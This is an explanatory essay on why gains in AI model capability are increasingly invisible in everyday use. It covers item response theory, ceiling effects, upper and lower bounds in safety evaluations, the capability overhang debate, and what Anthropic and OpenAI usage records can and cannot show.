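# Detecting AI capability gains that ordinary use no longer reveals

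## How a model can improve without its users seeing it

Developers of large language models release stronger versions every few months. Capability evaluators assess how much more a new version can do using test scores, records of use, controlled trials and the impressions of people who work with the models. Those impressions have become much less informative because the strongest models now handle most everyday requests well. When the old version already succeeded at a request, the new one has no room to do visibly better.

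In a hypothetical example, a small firm replaces one model with its successor. The staff use it to draft emails, summarise reports, repair spreadsheet formulas and explain tax forms. Both models get nearly all of this right. The new one can also finish, about half the time, a software project that would take an engineer days, while the old one nearly always failed. Nobody at the firm has such a project, so the staff notice little difference.

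*Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) described the problem when newspapers were reporting a slowdown in AI. On the hardest set of a doctoral-level science test, the best model of June 2023 scored barely above chance. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 passed human experts, and by December its successor o3 had improved on that by another 10%. Most people could not have noticed, because they do not do graduate-level science. Chatbots also still failed at trivial tasks, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", and Lovely thought these failures made progress elsewhere easy to dismiss. Such failures have since become rarer, so the main obstacle to noticing progress is now the shortage of hard questions in ordinary use.

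### Latent, elicited and exercised capability

Part of the difficulty is that "capability" can mean several things. *Latent capability* is what a model could do under good conditions, whether or not anyone has asked it to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from Harding and Sharadin, under which a system can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Whether a model gets a fair try depends on what people supply, such as a clear prompt, suitable tools and enough computation. *Elicited capability* is what the model does when testers supply these things, and it varies with their skill and budget. *Exercised capability* is the part that actual use calls on.

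Neither elicited nor exercised capability can exceed latent capability, but either can exceed the other. Testers can give a model problems that no customer has, and customers sometimes find a use that no tester thought of. Anthropic found signs in records of its coding tool, Claude Code, that its Claude models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice, a gap it calls a deployment overhang.

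Test results can understate or overstate a model's underlying capability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A child who understands that other people can hold mistaken beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because the wording confuses her. Similarly, a model that has completed only its first stage of training may be unable to answer the same test in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the right ending than to the wrong one. A single correct answer does not prove competence either, because the model may have guessed.

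### What each observer has to go on

Users know better than anyone what they wanted and whether the answer helped, but each sees only the answers to their own requests, which show a small part of what the model does. Few users ever give the same hard request to both the old model and the new one.

Developers see far more than users because they hold the training records, can run any test they like on models nobody else has, and can study use in bulk. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026, with a method meant to protect privacy. Even a log of that size contains only what people chose to ask. It is also a poorer record of success than a user's own judgement, because users usually leave without saying whether the work was good.

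Regulators and independent evaluators can test public models themselves, but for everything else they depend on what developers let them see and publish. The evaluation nonprofit METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers must take much of the reasoning on trust.

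### The arithmetic of easy tasks

Item response theory (IRT), which exam designers developed in the 1950s and 1960s, makes the firm's situation precise. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each task together, on one scale. In its basic form the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b the chance is exactly one half. With a = 1, every further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The scale has no natural zero, and adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing.

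Researchers now apply the same idea to AI. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as a latent property that predicts success when combined with the demands of a task, and says that having more of it always helps. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "ability" only for performance within a specified test domain and procedure, and warns against reading it as general intelligence.

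Suppose that a = 1, the old model has ability 3, and the new one has ability 6. Easy, everyday tasks have difficulty −2, and hard tasks have difficulty 6. Out of every thousand requests, 995 are easy and 5 are hard. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any mix in which the large majority of requests are easy.

| | Old model (θ = 3) | New model (θ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks (b = −2) | 99.3% | 99.97% |
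| Hard tasks (b = 6) | 4.7% | 50% |
| All requests together | 98.9% | 99.7% |

The old model almost never succeeds on hard tasks, while the new one succeeds about half the time, often enough to be worth trying. But overall success rises by less than one percentage point. An attentive person who makes ten requests a day might notice a failure about every five weeks instead of about every nine days. Nearly three quarters of the avoided failures are on easy tasks, though, so this person would mostly notice greater reliability on work the old model could already do. They would make a hard request only once every twenty days.

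The next gain of the same size is even harder to see. If ability rises from 6 to 9, success on hard tasks goes from 50% to 95%, but the overall rate rises only from 99.7% to 99.97%. How visible a gain is depends heavily on the user's mix of requests, though. An engineer whose requests split evenly between easy and hard would notice the first improvement without statistics, because it would lift overall success from 52% to 75%.

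When nearly every test-taker scores close to the maximum, the scores reveal little about differences in ability. Statisticians call this a *ceiling effect*. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) deliberately created one by selecting the test questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly and examining only newer models' correct answers to them. These answers could not distinguish one newer model from another, so the best available estimate was to assign every newer model the average ability of the older ones. That estimate typically differed by more than one unit from ability measured properly, on the harder questions.

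### Why a bigger sample is only a partial cure

A developer with millions of requests to examine can clearly detect even a change in success rate from 99.3% to 99.97%, but each easy request provides little information about ability. When a = 1, that information is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. It is largest, at 0.25, when the task matches the model's ability and success is as likely as failure, and it shrinks towards zero as success becomes certain. To learn as much about ability as from 100 well-matched tasks, an analyst needs about 3,800 tasks that are 5 units too easy, or 75,000 that are 8 units too easy. In the example above, the everyday tasks were 5 units too easy for the old model and are 8 units too easy for the new one, so the same log became about twenty times less informative when the model improved.

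Test analysts often discard questions that every model answers the same way. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 test questions. Before fitting their statistical model, they dropped 1,685 questions (8%) on which every text-generating model had given the same answer. Most of these answers were correct.

Still, 75,000 requests is not many for a large developer. If the basic formula described everything that happens in use, volume would make up for ease. It does not, because some failures have nothing to do with ability. A user leaves out the file that the request refers to, or presses the wrong rating button. An automatic grader has the wrong answer on record. Land and Bikel used an extended formula that allows for this:

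P(success) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the success rate of a test-taker who only guesses, and d is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong one. Where d is below 1, no improvement in the model can bring its success rate to 1. For most questions the fitted d was very close to 1. But Land and Bikel also flagged 874 questions on which the pattern of answers fit better if stronger models were *more* likely to miss the official answer. According to reference labels they obtained from another AI model, 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong answer key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Some of the errors had been copied from older tests. These were published tests with answer keys, so it would be surprising if casual user ratings had fewer errors.

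A small amount of such noise is enough to spoil the measurement. Suppose that 2% of easy requests are recorded as failures whatever the model does, and that ability rises from 6 to 9. The recorded failure rate on easy tasks then falls from 2.03% to 2.00%. An analyst would need roughly 1.6 million requests for each model for that difference to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even then, the drop might not reflect a gain in ability, because slightly clearer requests or a slightly different crowd of users could produce the same drop by cutting the noise from 2% to 1.97%. Collecting more data would reduce the random error but would not show which explanation was right.

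A large log may show that something changed without showing how much. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that even proper tests have this weakness: a higher score is a reason to think one model is better than another, but a small increase in score could reflect a very large gain in capability or almost none. The IRT scale is an attempt to measure these gains better, but it needs tasks that the models sometimes fail.

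### Lower and upper bounds

A *lower bound* on capability is evidence that a model can do at least a stated amount, and an *upper bound* is evidence that it can do no more than a stated amount. Easy tasks supply only lower bounds. A thousand well-written emails suggest that a model's ability is far above what writing emails requires, but they fit an ability of 6 about as well as an ability of 30. To get an upper bound, testers need tasks that the model fails, and they need to try hard enough to rule out a bad prompt or a missing tool as the reason.

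A test can set a much more precise lower bound on a model's ability than upper bound. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is a little under half the central estimate, while the upper end is more than five times as large. Opus 4.6 had succeeded at over 80% of the tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. In November METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

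For many purposes, a lower bound on a model's capability is enough. A firm choosing a model, for example, only needs to know that it can do the firm's work. Safety decisions usually depend on an upper bound, because a developer that wants to release a model with modest safeguards has to argue that the model *cannot* do certain dangerous things. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a member of METR's staff, makes this point about the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which justify releases partly by upper bounds on risk. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative safety margin above them, since better prompting or tools may reveal more capability. That is sensible advice, but a lower bound is little help in deciding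 how wide the margin should be.

Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when it argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that on the crucial question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer available was "<50% chance". Answers to that question alone would be consistent with a risk anywhere from 0% to 50%.

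METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for different reasons. It had its own test results, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The lack of such reports is some evidence of an upper limit on the model's capabilities, because among so many users a few were surely attempting very hard tasks. It would be much weaker evidence about a capability that few people try to use or that people keep secret when they find it, and it is unavailable for a model that hasn't been released.

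## The capability overhang argument and its critics

Months of public use without an alarming report gave METR some reassurance about Opus 4.6. How much reassurance this should give depends on how much of a model's capability can go unused. AI companies and researchers call such unused capability a *capability overhang*. The phrase comes from an older one about computers, and people now apply it to several different gaps, only some of which ordinary use could reveal.

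### From spare computers to unused abilities

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was an early user of the older phrase "hardware overhang". In *Hard takeoff* (2008), he asked how fast an AI might improve once it could work on its own design. A processor of the time ran two billion steps a second, compared with about a hundred firings a second for a neuron, but nobody knew how to make the processor think. If somebody found out, high-grade thought might suddenly run at computer speed. Yudkowsky was already applying "overhang" to more than hardware. He counted people's failure to make full use of the experimental data they had gathered as a subtler overhang.

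*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) reports a talk Sandberg gave with Carl Shulman on when spare computing power would build up. If hardware limits AI, the first human-level system will need nearly the largest computer its builders can afford, leaving little for running copies. If software limits AI, computers will keep improving until researchers find the missing insight, and by then there will be enough hardware to run many copies at once. A long stretch of disappointing progress could therefore come just before a very abrupt change if software is the limit.

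Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put spare hardware into a wider account of how quickly AI might pass from human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the central formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project can grow enormously just by buying more hardware. Bostrom thought existing "content" might also lower recalcitrance, since a machine that could read well could quickly learn what is on the internet.

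A commenter on the guide objected that developers were unlikely to reach human-level AI without using resources as useful as the text and hardware along the way. This turned out to be right for text, since developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models could do expert work. Another commenter suggested that a weaker system might be unable to use a resource, just as a machine that cannot read gains nothing from a library, but conceded that someone would then have to explain the sudden jump in ability.

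Some people who worried about AI used hardware overhang to argue that developers should advance quickly, so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's computing power and change would stay gradual. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to align such systems.

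The term "overhang" never gained an agreed definition. *Taboo compute overhang* reports that the writer's friends gave different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" meant. The post offered a candidate definition, that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but mainly advised people to define the phrase every time or avoid it.

### Four gaps that share the name

In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do. He was describing a gap between what existing software can do and what people know it can do. The word "overhang" is now used for at least four different gaps.

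*Unused hardware* is computing power that better software could turn into more powerful AI. It is not latent capability, because no existing model has the resulting abilities yet, so even perfect testing of today's models would not find them.

*Capability not yet elicited* is the part of a model's latent capability that nobody has brought out. It may be large. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that what a system can do may differ greatly between ideal and realistic conditions. Skilled testers can narrow this gap and may be the first to discover it.

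Testers may already have shown that a model can do something that most customers never ask it to do. The deployment overhang described in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is an example.

OpenAI published three definitions of capability overhang within four days in January 2026. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares what AI tools can do with how typical users are using them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what AI systems can do with the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, defines it as the gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. These definitions can give different results. A doctor who saves an hour a day by asking simple questions captures a lot of value while using very little of the tools' capability. If everyone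 used AI equally badly, Osborne's gap would be zero and the other two would be huge. OpenAI's headline figure, that heavy users draw on seven times as much "thinking" as typical ones, fits Osborne's definition best. According to a footnote in the report, the figure does not accurately measure the tools' true capability ceiling.

*Capability in unreleased models* is available to a developer's staff and perhaps a few partners, but no prompt gives the public access to it. A capability can also move from one gap to another as models improve. Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reported Clark's account of how Mythos, a model Anthropic unveiled that April, came about. After seeing what earlier models could do in cybersecurity, Anthropic expected its next really big model to have such abilities without anyone needing to elicit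 them. An ability may therefore start as something only experts can elicit, become routine inside the company, and go unused by most customers after release.

### The argument

Spare hardware drops out at this point, because the argument concerns models that already exist. It can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People's use of AI follows their needs and habits more than it follows the limits of the models.
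2. Most of those needs are for tasks that the strongest models already do well.
3. Developers keep raising capability whether or not users ask for more.
4. Removing a single bottleneck can bring a large unused store into use quickly. The bottleneck might be a missing tool, a poor scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps), a high price or a lack of trust.
5. Calm in daily use is therefore weak evidence that capability has stayed flat, and a poor guide to how calm the coming months will be.

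The conclusion combines a claim that calm is weak evidence with a warning about the future. Only the warning depends on the possibility that unused capability could come into use quickly, since calm could be weak evidence even if this always happened slowly.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose an observer puts the chance that the newest model was a large jump at 30%. If there was no jump, daily use is certain to stay quiet. If there was one, use is still 90% likely to stay quiet, because few people make requests that would expose it. After a quiet period the observer should conclude:

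P(jump | quiet) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.97 ≈ 0.28

The quiet period has moved the estimate by two percentage points. The 90% is invented, and nearly everything depends on it:

| Chance that use stays quiet after a large jump | Chance of a jump, given quiet use |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 2% |

The applicable row depends on which users the observer is watching. Office staff who draft emails probably belong near the top of the table. Mathematicians or security researchers, who bring problems that the old model could not solve, belong much lower, so their silence should count for more.

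Waiting longer helps less than it would if the months were independent. In that case, if each month had a 90% chance of staying quiet after a jump, ten quiet months would lower the estimated probability of a jump from 30% to 13%. But a firm with no hard projects in January will probably have none in June either, and if that lack explains every quiet month, ten of them provide little more evidence than one.

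### How well the premises hold up

There is good evidence that habit shapes use. ChatGPT users once had to select a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, from a menu. In August 2025 ChatGPT began choosing the model for them, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of free users using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Their needs are very unlikely to have changed that much in a week. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest autonomous sessions in Claude Code lengthened steadily across several model releases. If capability alone had driven the increase, session length should have jumped with new releases.

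The premise that most needs are easy is plausible, but the usual figures do not establish it. Message counts show only how often people use a chatbot. The amount of computation behind each answer does not reliably show how difficult the question was, because a model can use a lot of computation on an easy one. The premise is also about the number of requests, and a few difficult ones could matter more to the economy, or to safety, than all the rest.

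People inside AI companies describe capability growing ahead of demand. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, has remarked that researchers work for months, produce something impressive, and then one of them messages Simo to ask how the company will use it. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) opens *How will OpenAI compete?*, an essay on the company's strategy, with this remark and takes it as a sign that product managers at AI labs have little control over their own plans. Over several years, though, customers do help pay for the next model. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. A long slump in demand would presumably slow capability eventually, but it would not do so within the few months between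 releases.

ChatGPT is the best example of a capability overhang being released quickly. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, recalled that the same basic models had been available to programmers for almost a year before the chatbot came out. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw capability, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. The example is imperfect because the team had also added conversational data to the training, which had a large positive effect. Still, a fairly small change to a model turned something that programmers were using into what OpenAI describes as the fastest-adopted technology in history.

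Businesses can face several obstacles at once. Estrada quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reporting from a meeting of finance executives that deployment "hinges on ROI, clean data, and simpler systems". A hospital may need all of these, as well as its lawyers' consent, before it can use a model on patient records. Meeting one requirement will not release unused capability while the others remain unmet. It is most likely to be released quickly where only one obstacle remains, as was the case for someone in 2022 who had a web browser but could not program.

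### Whether the unused capability is worth having

People may leave a model's capabilities unused because those capabilities wouldn't help them. Evans suspects that OpenAI's talk of a gap is "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that many people want and keep using. Someone who can't think of a use for ChatGPT this week may not think of one when OpenAI releases a better model. They may not know what to type into an empty text box, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for their work, however good the model is.

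*OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an article on the German technology site heise online, pointed out that the warning is also advertising, since OpenAI would profit from the heavier use it recommends, and that AI may not yet be ready for use everywhere. OpenAI's figures also cannot show that using more AI makes a country more productive. OpenAI had presented it as a problem that 19% of active business users had never tried its data analysis tool, but heise replied that some of them may have no data to analyse. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) looks at the matter from the buyer's side and warns that some AI systems offer more capability and complexity than the problem requires.

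An interested party can be right, but heise's complaint about the figures is sound. The gap between heavy and typical users does not show what typical users would gain by imitating heavy users.

Unreliability is another reason not to use a capability. Suppose successfully using a model for a task saves a worker eight hours, but instructing the model and checking its work takes two hours whether it succeeds or not. If p is the chance of success, the expected saving is 8p − 2 hours. At 10% the worker loses more than an hour per attempt, at 25% the attempt breaks even, and at 50% it saves two hours. If one failure in five also gets past the check and takes 20 hours to fix, the saving at 50% disappears. METR usually sets its time horizons at a 50% success rate, so a model can have a long time horizon and still be useless to an employer for tasks of that length.

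These numbers also support part of the reply. The worker has no reason to change anything when a model improves from 10% to 20%, but does when it reaches 30%. Automatic checking could also give the worker a reason to change, even if the model stayed the same. Someone searching for a security flaw, or for a proof that a computer can check, can tolerate hundreds of failures for one success. A capability may therefore be useless to nearly every customer but still matter a great deal to an attacker or a regulator.

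Evans's objection seriously weakens the promise that countries will grow rich by using more of what they already have, but it doesn't weaken the claim about evidence. If a better model gives most people nothing new to do, an observer should expect little visible change in use after a large jump in capability, and the figure in the Bayes calculation should be above 90%.

### Whether competition would close the gap

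Competition is a more serious objection to the claim about evidence. If unused capability is worth money, people should try to exploit it. Evans counts about half a dozen organisations with nearly equivalent frontier models, overtaking one another every few weeks, and thousands of entrepreneurs trying to build on them. If one company leaves a useful ability unused, a rival can build the missing tool or cut the price. Capability would then come into use through many small changes. An observer who believed this might put the chance that use would show no sign of a large jump for six months at only 20%. Six months without a sign would then lower the 30% estimate to 8%. The same reasoning appears in the comment on Bostrom's chapter, that people use up good resources as they go.

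The ChatGPT case suggests that entrepreneurs can take a while to find a use for a new ability. For almost a year, any programmer with access could have tried to build a popular chatbot on those models, but in the end OpenAI built it, and the speed of adoption shocked the company. Now that stronger models arrive every few months, a year's delay would span several of them. Even if entrepreneurs find a use for each new ability fairly soon, the stock of unused abilities will grow whenever developers add them faster than people start using them. Outside firms also cannot build products on a model that its developer has not released, or earn much from an ability that has no lawful buyer.

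Both sides can cite ChatGPT as evidence, so better tests are needed. One would hold the model fixed and give a random half of its users a new tool or a lower price. If the model has useful capabilities that people aren't yet using, those users should soon take on harder work, succeed at it, and save time even after checking the results. If Evans is right, most will carry on as before. The jump in the use of reasoning models in August 2025 was not such a test, because OpenAI introduced GPT-5 at the same time and because people can use a reasoning model without benefiting from it.

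Researchers can also test the argument on old models. When a use of AI suddenly becomes popular, they can try the same task on models from a year earlier, first with the tools of that time and then with today's. If the old model succeeds with the old tools, people had left the ability unused. If it succeeds only with the new ones, the ability was there but nobody had elicited it. If it fails with both, people probably began using the ability soon after models gained it. Short delays between ability and use across many cases would support the critics.

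The same records could replace the invented 90% with an estimate. Researchers would list past jumps in capability and count how many went unnoticed in daily use. They would have to identify the jumps from tests, because a list based on what users noticed would leave out the ones they missed.

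## What usage records show and what they miss

Developers already have records of what people have asked their models to do, which provide part of what such a count would need. People could read only a small fraction of these records, and doing so would invade users' privacy, so developers have a model read them.

### How a model reads the records

Anthropic studies usage records with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how it works. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample. The software tallies the numerical and multiple-choice answers and sorts free-text answers into groups with similar meanings. Claude then writes a short description of each group. Groups with too few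 conversations or accounts are merged with others or dropped. Researchers see only the descriptions and the counts.

The results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. If a researcher asked for each user's attitude to running, Claude would assign one to everybody, including people who only wanted a book recommendation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so a small change in a group's size may mean nothing. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is.

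The method does detect sudden changes in people's needs well, though. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) replaced week-long samples with continuous ones. On 14 April, just before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and by the 16th they had dropped sharply. The same records would probably show if a new model changed people's requests as quickly.

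### Longer turns in Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy measured how long Claude Code works before stopping. A *turn* runs from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median didn't show this increase. It was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every other percentile below the 99th was stable too.

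Experienced users also supervised Claude differently. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than approving each step. Some of the difference may be survivorship bias, since people who never came to trust the tool are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

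Usage by Anthropic's own staff provided a second line of evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged which ones succeeded.

The gain in ability behind this doubling depends on the starting rate. In the basic IRT formula with a = 1, going from 10% to 20% takes 0.8 units of ability, while going from 40% to 80% takes 1.8. The top level of complexity also has no upper limit, so if staff brought harder tasks as the models improved, the doubling understates the gain.

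### What smooth growth can prove

Anthropic concluded from both findings that there was a significant deployment overhang. The staff figures support this only weakly, because the models changed between August and December. Staff may have intervened less in December because the newer models needed less help, in which case the August models were already working with as much autonomy as they could handle.

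Turn length rose smoothly, and one argument is that better models would have produced jumps instead. Anthropic suggested that the rise came from experienced users gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks, and from improvements to the product.

A sudden gain in capability can still produce a smooth curve if people take weeks to discover it. Anthropic's chart also averaged over seven days, which would blur any jump. Anthropic's employees seem to react faster than the public. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reported that employees start tackling harder problems as soon as a new model is available. A delay among other users would be a deployment overhang that lasted weeks and then closed.

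Changes in who was using Claude Code are harder to rule out. Suppose the share of turns longer than t falls in proportion to 1/t^1.5, which roughly fits both a median of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes. Now let newcomers double the number of turns without making any long ones. The new 99.9th percentile is the old 99.8th:

45 minutes × (1/2)^(1/1.5) ≈ 28 minutes

The longest turns appear to have shrunk by more than a third, although neither the model nor any existing user has changed. A change in the mix of users can also make the longest turns appear to grow. If the people who make all the long turns went from 5% to 10% of the traffic, the 99.9th percentile of turn length would rise from 25 to about 40 minutes, which is most of the increase Anthropic found.

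Something like the first case may have happened. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic thought the likely reasons included the new users and the end of holiday hobby projects. The AI newsletter Latent Space read the same chart as showing a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The overhang argument relies on the absence of such jumps, so a rebound would count against it, though a single one after an unusual month is weak evidence.

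An influx of beginners can also make both requests and results look worse while the model is getting better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, use of Claude spread to more kinds of task but became simpler. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for task, model and country.

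Faster models also shorten turns. In its fast mode, Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as quickly, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing output would take 18 minutes. Splitting work among several agents running in parallel shortens turns too. The increase Anthropic measured therefore probably understates the growth in how much work Claude did per turn.

Product changes could also have lengthened the longest turns, since Anthropic was improving Claude Code daily. The June report compared products using the same model family, Sonnet, and found that Claude had 0.26 points more autonomy, on a five-point scale, in Claude Code than in the chat and office products. Across all models, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one took a single prompt. If product improvements did lengthen the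 longest turns, the models had already been capable of more, and the software around them had limited them rather than users' caution.

Some deployment overhang seems likely, since several of these explanations involve people getting more out of models they already had. Its size can't be determined from turn lengths. A better test would follow established users of one unchanged model. If their tasks grew harder while their success rate held steady, the model must have been capable of more than they had first asked of it.

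### Turn length is not a time horizon

Dividing METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 by the length of the longest Claude Code turns is not a meaningful way to measure the overhang. The time horizon was nearly five hours and the 99.9th percentile turn was about 42 minutes, which gives a ratio of about seven.

METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time Claude spent. A task that would take a person five hours might take a model 20 minutes, which would count as a 20-minute turn. If the next version did the same task in ten minutes, its turn would be half as long, but its time horizon would be no shorter. METR also tests models without human interaction, whereas Claude Code users can interrupt Claude, and Claude stops to ask them questions. A time horizon is also tied to a success rate, while a turn counts towards the percentile whether it succeeded or not.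 Anthropic cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable.

### OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens

In a January 2026 report, OpenAI measured depth of use by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a reasoning model generates before it answers. OpenAI assumed that harder questions usually make the model reason for longer. To keep users comparable, it included only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay the same price for the same access.

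The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. Heavy users therefore sent perhaps two and a half times as many messages and gave the model more work in each. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many tokens as the median subscriber, and more than five times as many per message. The employee figures exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and requests sent by other software, which the company's engineers and researchers mostly use. But if "average" means the mean, a few extremely heavy users could account for much of the 15-fold gap.

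OpenAI reported that 19% of active business users had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning, and 12% had never used search. The 86% who had used reasoning could have used it once in a year or fifty times a day.

As OpenAI concedes, these measures don't show how much its tools could do. They also cannot reveal a gain in capability. If a new model led everybody to use twice as many reasoning tokens, heavy users would still use seven times as many as typical users. If the new model needed half as many tokens for the same problem, use would look shallower.

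Token counts are also a rough guide to how demanding a request is. Anthropic's June report found that conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Token use tended to rise with the wages of the occupation that normally does the work. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about one twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A pharmacist's question about a dangerous drug interaction may require expert knowledge but only a short answer.

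Most people may have little reason to make the model think for long. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports a poll of US adults in which 58% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it to look up information, and only 18% for technical tasks.

### Measuring the work instead of the clock

Counting tasks has a similar weakness, because it gives minor and critical tasks equal weight. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* gives the example of a developer who uses Claude for ten code changes in a day, nine of them minor edits to documentation and one a critical change to infrastructure.

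Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, tried to estimate how substantial each task was from what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, calibrated against real job postings. The average session's estimated value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, with increases of about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. Over the same months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%.

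Rising task value is a better sign of growing capability than longer turns, because a faster model does not make a task less valuable. Value also rose within each kind of work, so a shift from one kind to another cannot explain all of the increase. But new users with bigger projects could explain it, and a freelancer's price reflects how much work a task takes a person, while the same task may be easy for a model. Anthropic uses the prices to compare tasks over time and warns against reading them as literal dollar values.

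The study also shows how much a success rate depends on the definition of success. Sessions were at least partly successful 77% of the time when users appeared to be novices at their task, and 91–92% of the time when they appeared to have intermediate or greater expertise. The higher rates leave little room to detect a better model. "Verified success" required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved code or explicit confirmation from the user. Only 15% of novices' sessions met that standard, compared with 28–33% for the other users.

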